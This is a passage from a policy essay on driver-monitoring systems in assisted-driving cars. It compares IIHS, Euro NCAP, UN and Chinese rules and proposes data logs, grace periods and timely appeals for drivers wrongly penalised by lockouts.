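- IIHS has an attentive test driver cover the camera, or drape a thin cloth over their own face, and expects the car to start its escalating warnings within 10 seconds.

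IIHS's approach is the hardest to cheat and would catch a driver who covers the camera with a banknote. But it treats a blocked view as the first step towards a lockout, even when the driver is watching the road. A car could meet IIHS's criteria and still be fair if it warned the driver, asked for a response and recorded a strike only if none came. However, an inattentive driver who had learned to respond would avoid the strike.

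Euro NCAP already rewards a lighter response to ambiguous glances. When a driver looks at a mirror or the instrument cluster for several seconds, carmakers get points if the car makes its collision or lane-keeping assistance more sensitive until the driver looks back. They get no points for sounding an alert. The added sensitivity protects the driver without a warning, but it may also make the car brake or steer unnecessarily.

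By contrast, the UN rule counts any look at the dashboard as looking away, so the car must warn a driver who spends five seconds reading one of its messages. Two of the monitors in What Car?'s test made this mistake. Regulators could fix this by exempting the time a driver needs to read a new message. The exemption would also give someone staring at the dashboard for other reasons a few extra seconds before the first warning.

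Half strikes for uncertain detections are still only an idea. A driver could exploit them by wearing dark glasses to make every detection uncertain, and could then ignore ten series of warnings instead of five before a suspension.

### Recording who caused the event

To avoid attribution errors, a company needs a record of what the car was doing, and the UN rule already makes companies collect some of this. At least once a year, they must tell the approval authority how often the system switched itself off because of failures, situations beyond its limits and other causes, and how often inattention led to an emergency stop. An authority could ask a company to review a sample of those stops and report how many involved attentive drivers, which would come close to a published rate of false strikes.

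Companies must also report serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. This prevents a company from omitting a crash because the driver took over at the last moment, as the Cybertruck driver did four seconds before impact. The information goes to the authority, but the main text gives drivers no right to see it.

China's new standard includes requirements for data recording, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard should provide a technical basis for tracing events afterwards, according to Science and Technology Daily's *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (2026). The recorded data could help a driver who is wrongly blamed for a crash, if the driver can get it. In 2024, the UK proposed extending the UN's rules on data storage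 for automated driving to driver-assistance systems.

A log of steering, braking, warnings and takeover requests would settle many attribution disputes without any video of the driver. It should include the raw inputs as well as the car's assessment of whether it could detect the lane, because that assessment is often wrong. Disputes about where the driver was looking require video, which is much more intrusive. To limit the intrusion, the car could store a short clip only when it records a strike, let only the driver release it, and delete it when the strike expires. At the rate of lockouts in the IIHS and MIT recordings, the car would store about one clip per driver per month.

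Another remedy is a grace period of some seconds after the car returns control to the driver, during which nothing counts as a strike. None of the three texts in the table includes one. Ten seconds would be reasonable, since Cadillac drivers needed about six before their attention to the road began to recover. The system in those cars switched off once every 21 miles, and at that rate grace periods would cover about 0.8% of driving time at 60 mph.

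The grace period covers some of the most dangerous seconds of the trip, so alarms should keep working throughout. It should apply only if the log shows that the car initiated the handover. Otherwise, drivers could provoke a handover to gain a few seconds without penalties. The grace period would matter most in company vehicles, where an employer's camera may keep scoring the driver after the automation has switched off.

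### Appeals that arrive in time

Neither the UN rule's main text nor IIHS's protocol requires an appeals process for drivers, though appeals are common in content moderation. The UN rule requires companies to explain to buyers how the car detects inattention and handles privacy. EU data-protection law lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. Neither provision gives a locked-out driver a quick decision on whether the lockout was fair.

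The main difficulty is reviewing short penalties in time. A one-trip lockout will end before anyone can review it, a Tesla strike can expire after 3.5 days, and even a week's suspension may end before an ordinary complaint gets an answer. It would make more sense to review the evidence automatically before these penalties begin than to wait for the driver to object.

This need not involve many cases. Only one driver in the IIHS and MIT recordings had more than four lockouts in a month, and a reviewer might have been able to tell from the clips whether the driver or the sensor was at fault. The drawbacks are that a stranger sees footage from inside the car and that a careless driver keeps the feature during the review. A company could limit the second drawback by suspending the feature at once if the clips show the driver holding a phone or with their eyes closed.

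A slower appeal is still worthwhile for lasting penalties, such as a permanent ban, a lost bonus or a mark on an employee's record. The reviewer should be independent of the manager who imposed the penalty and see the original evidence, not just the monitor's output.
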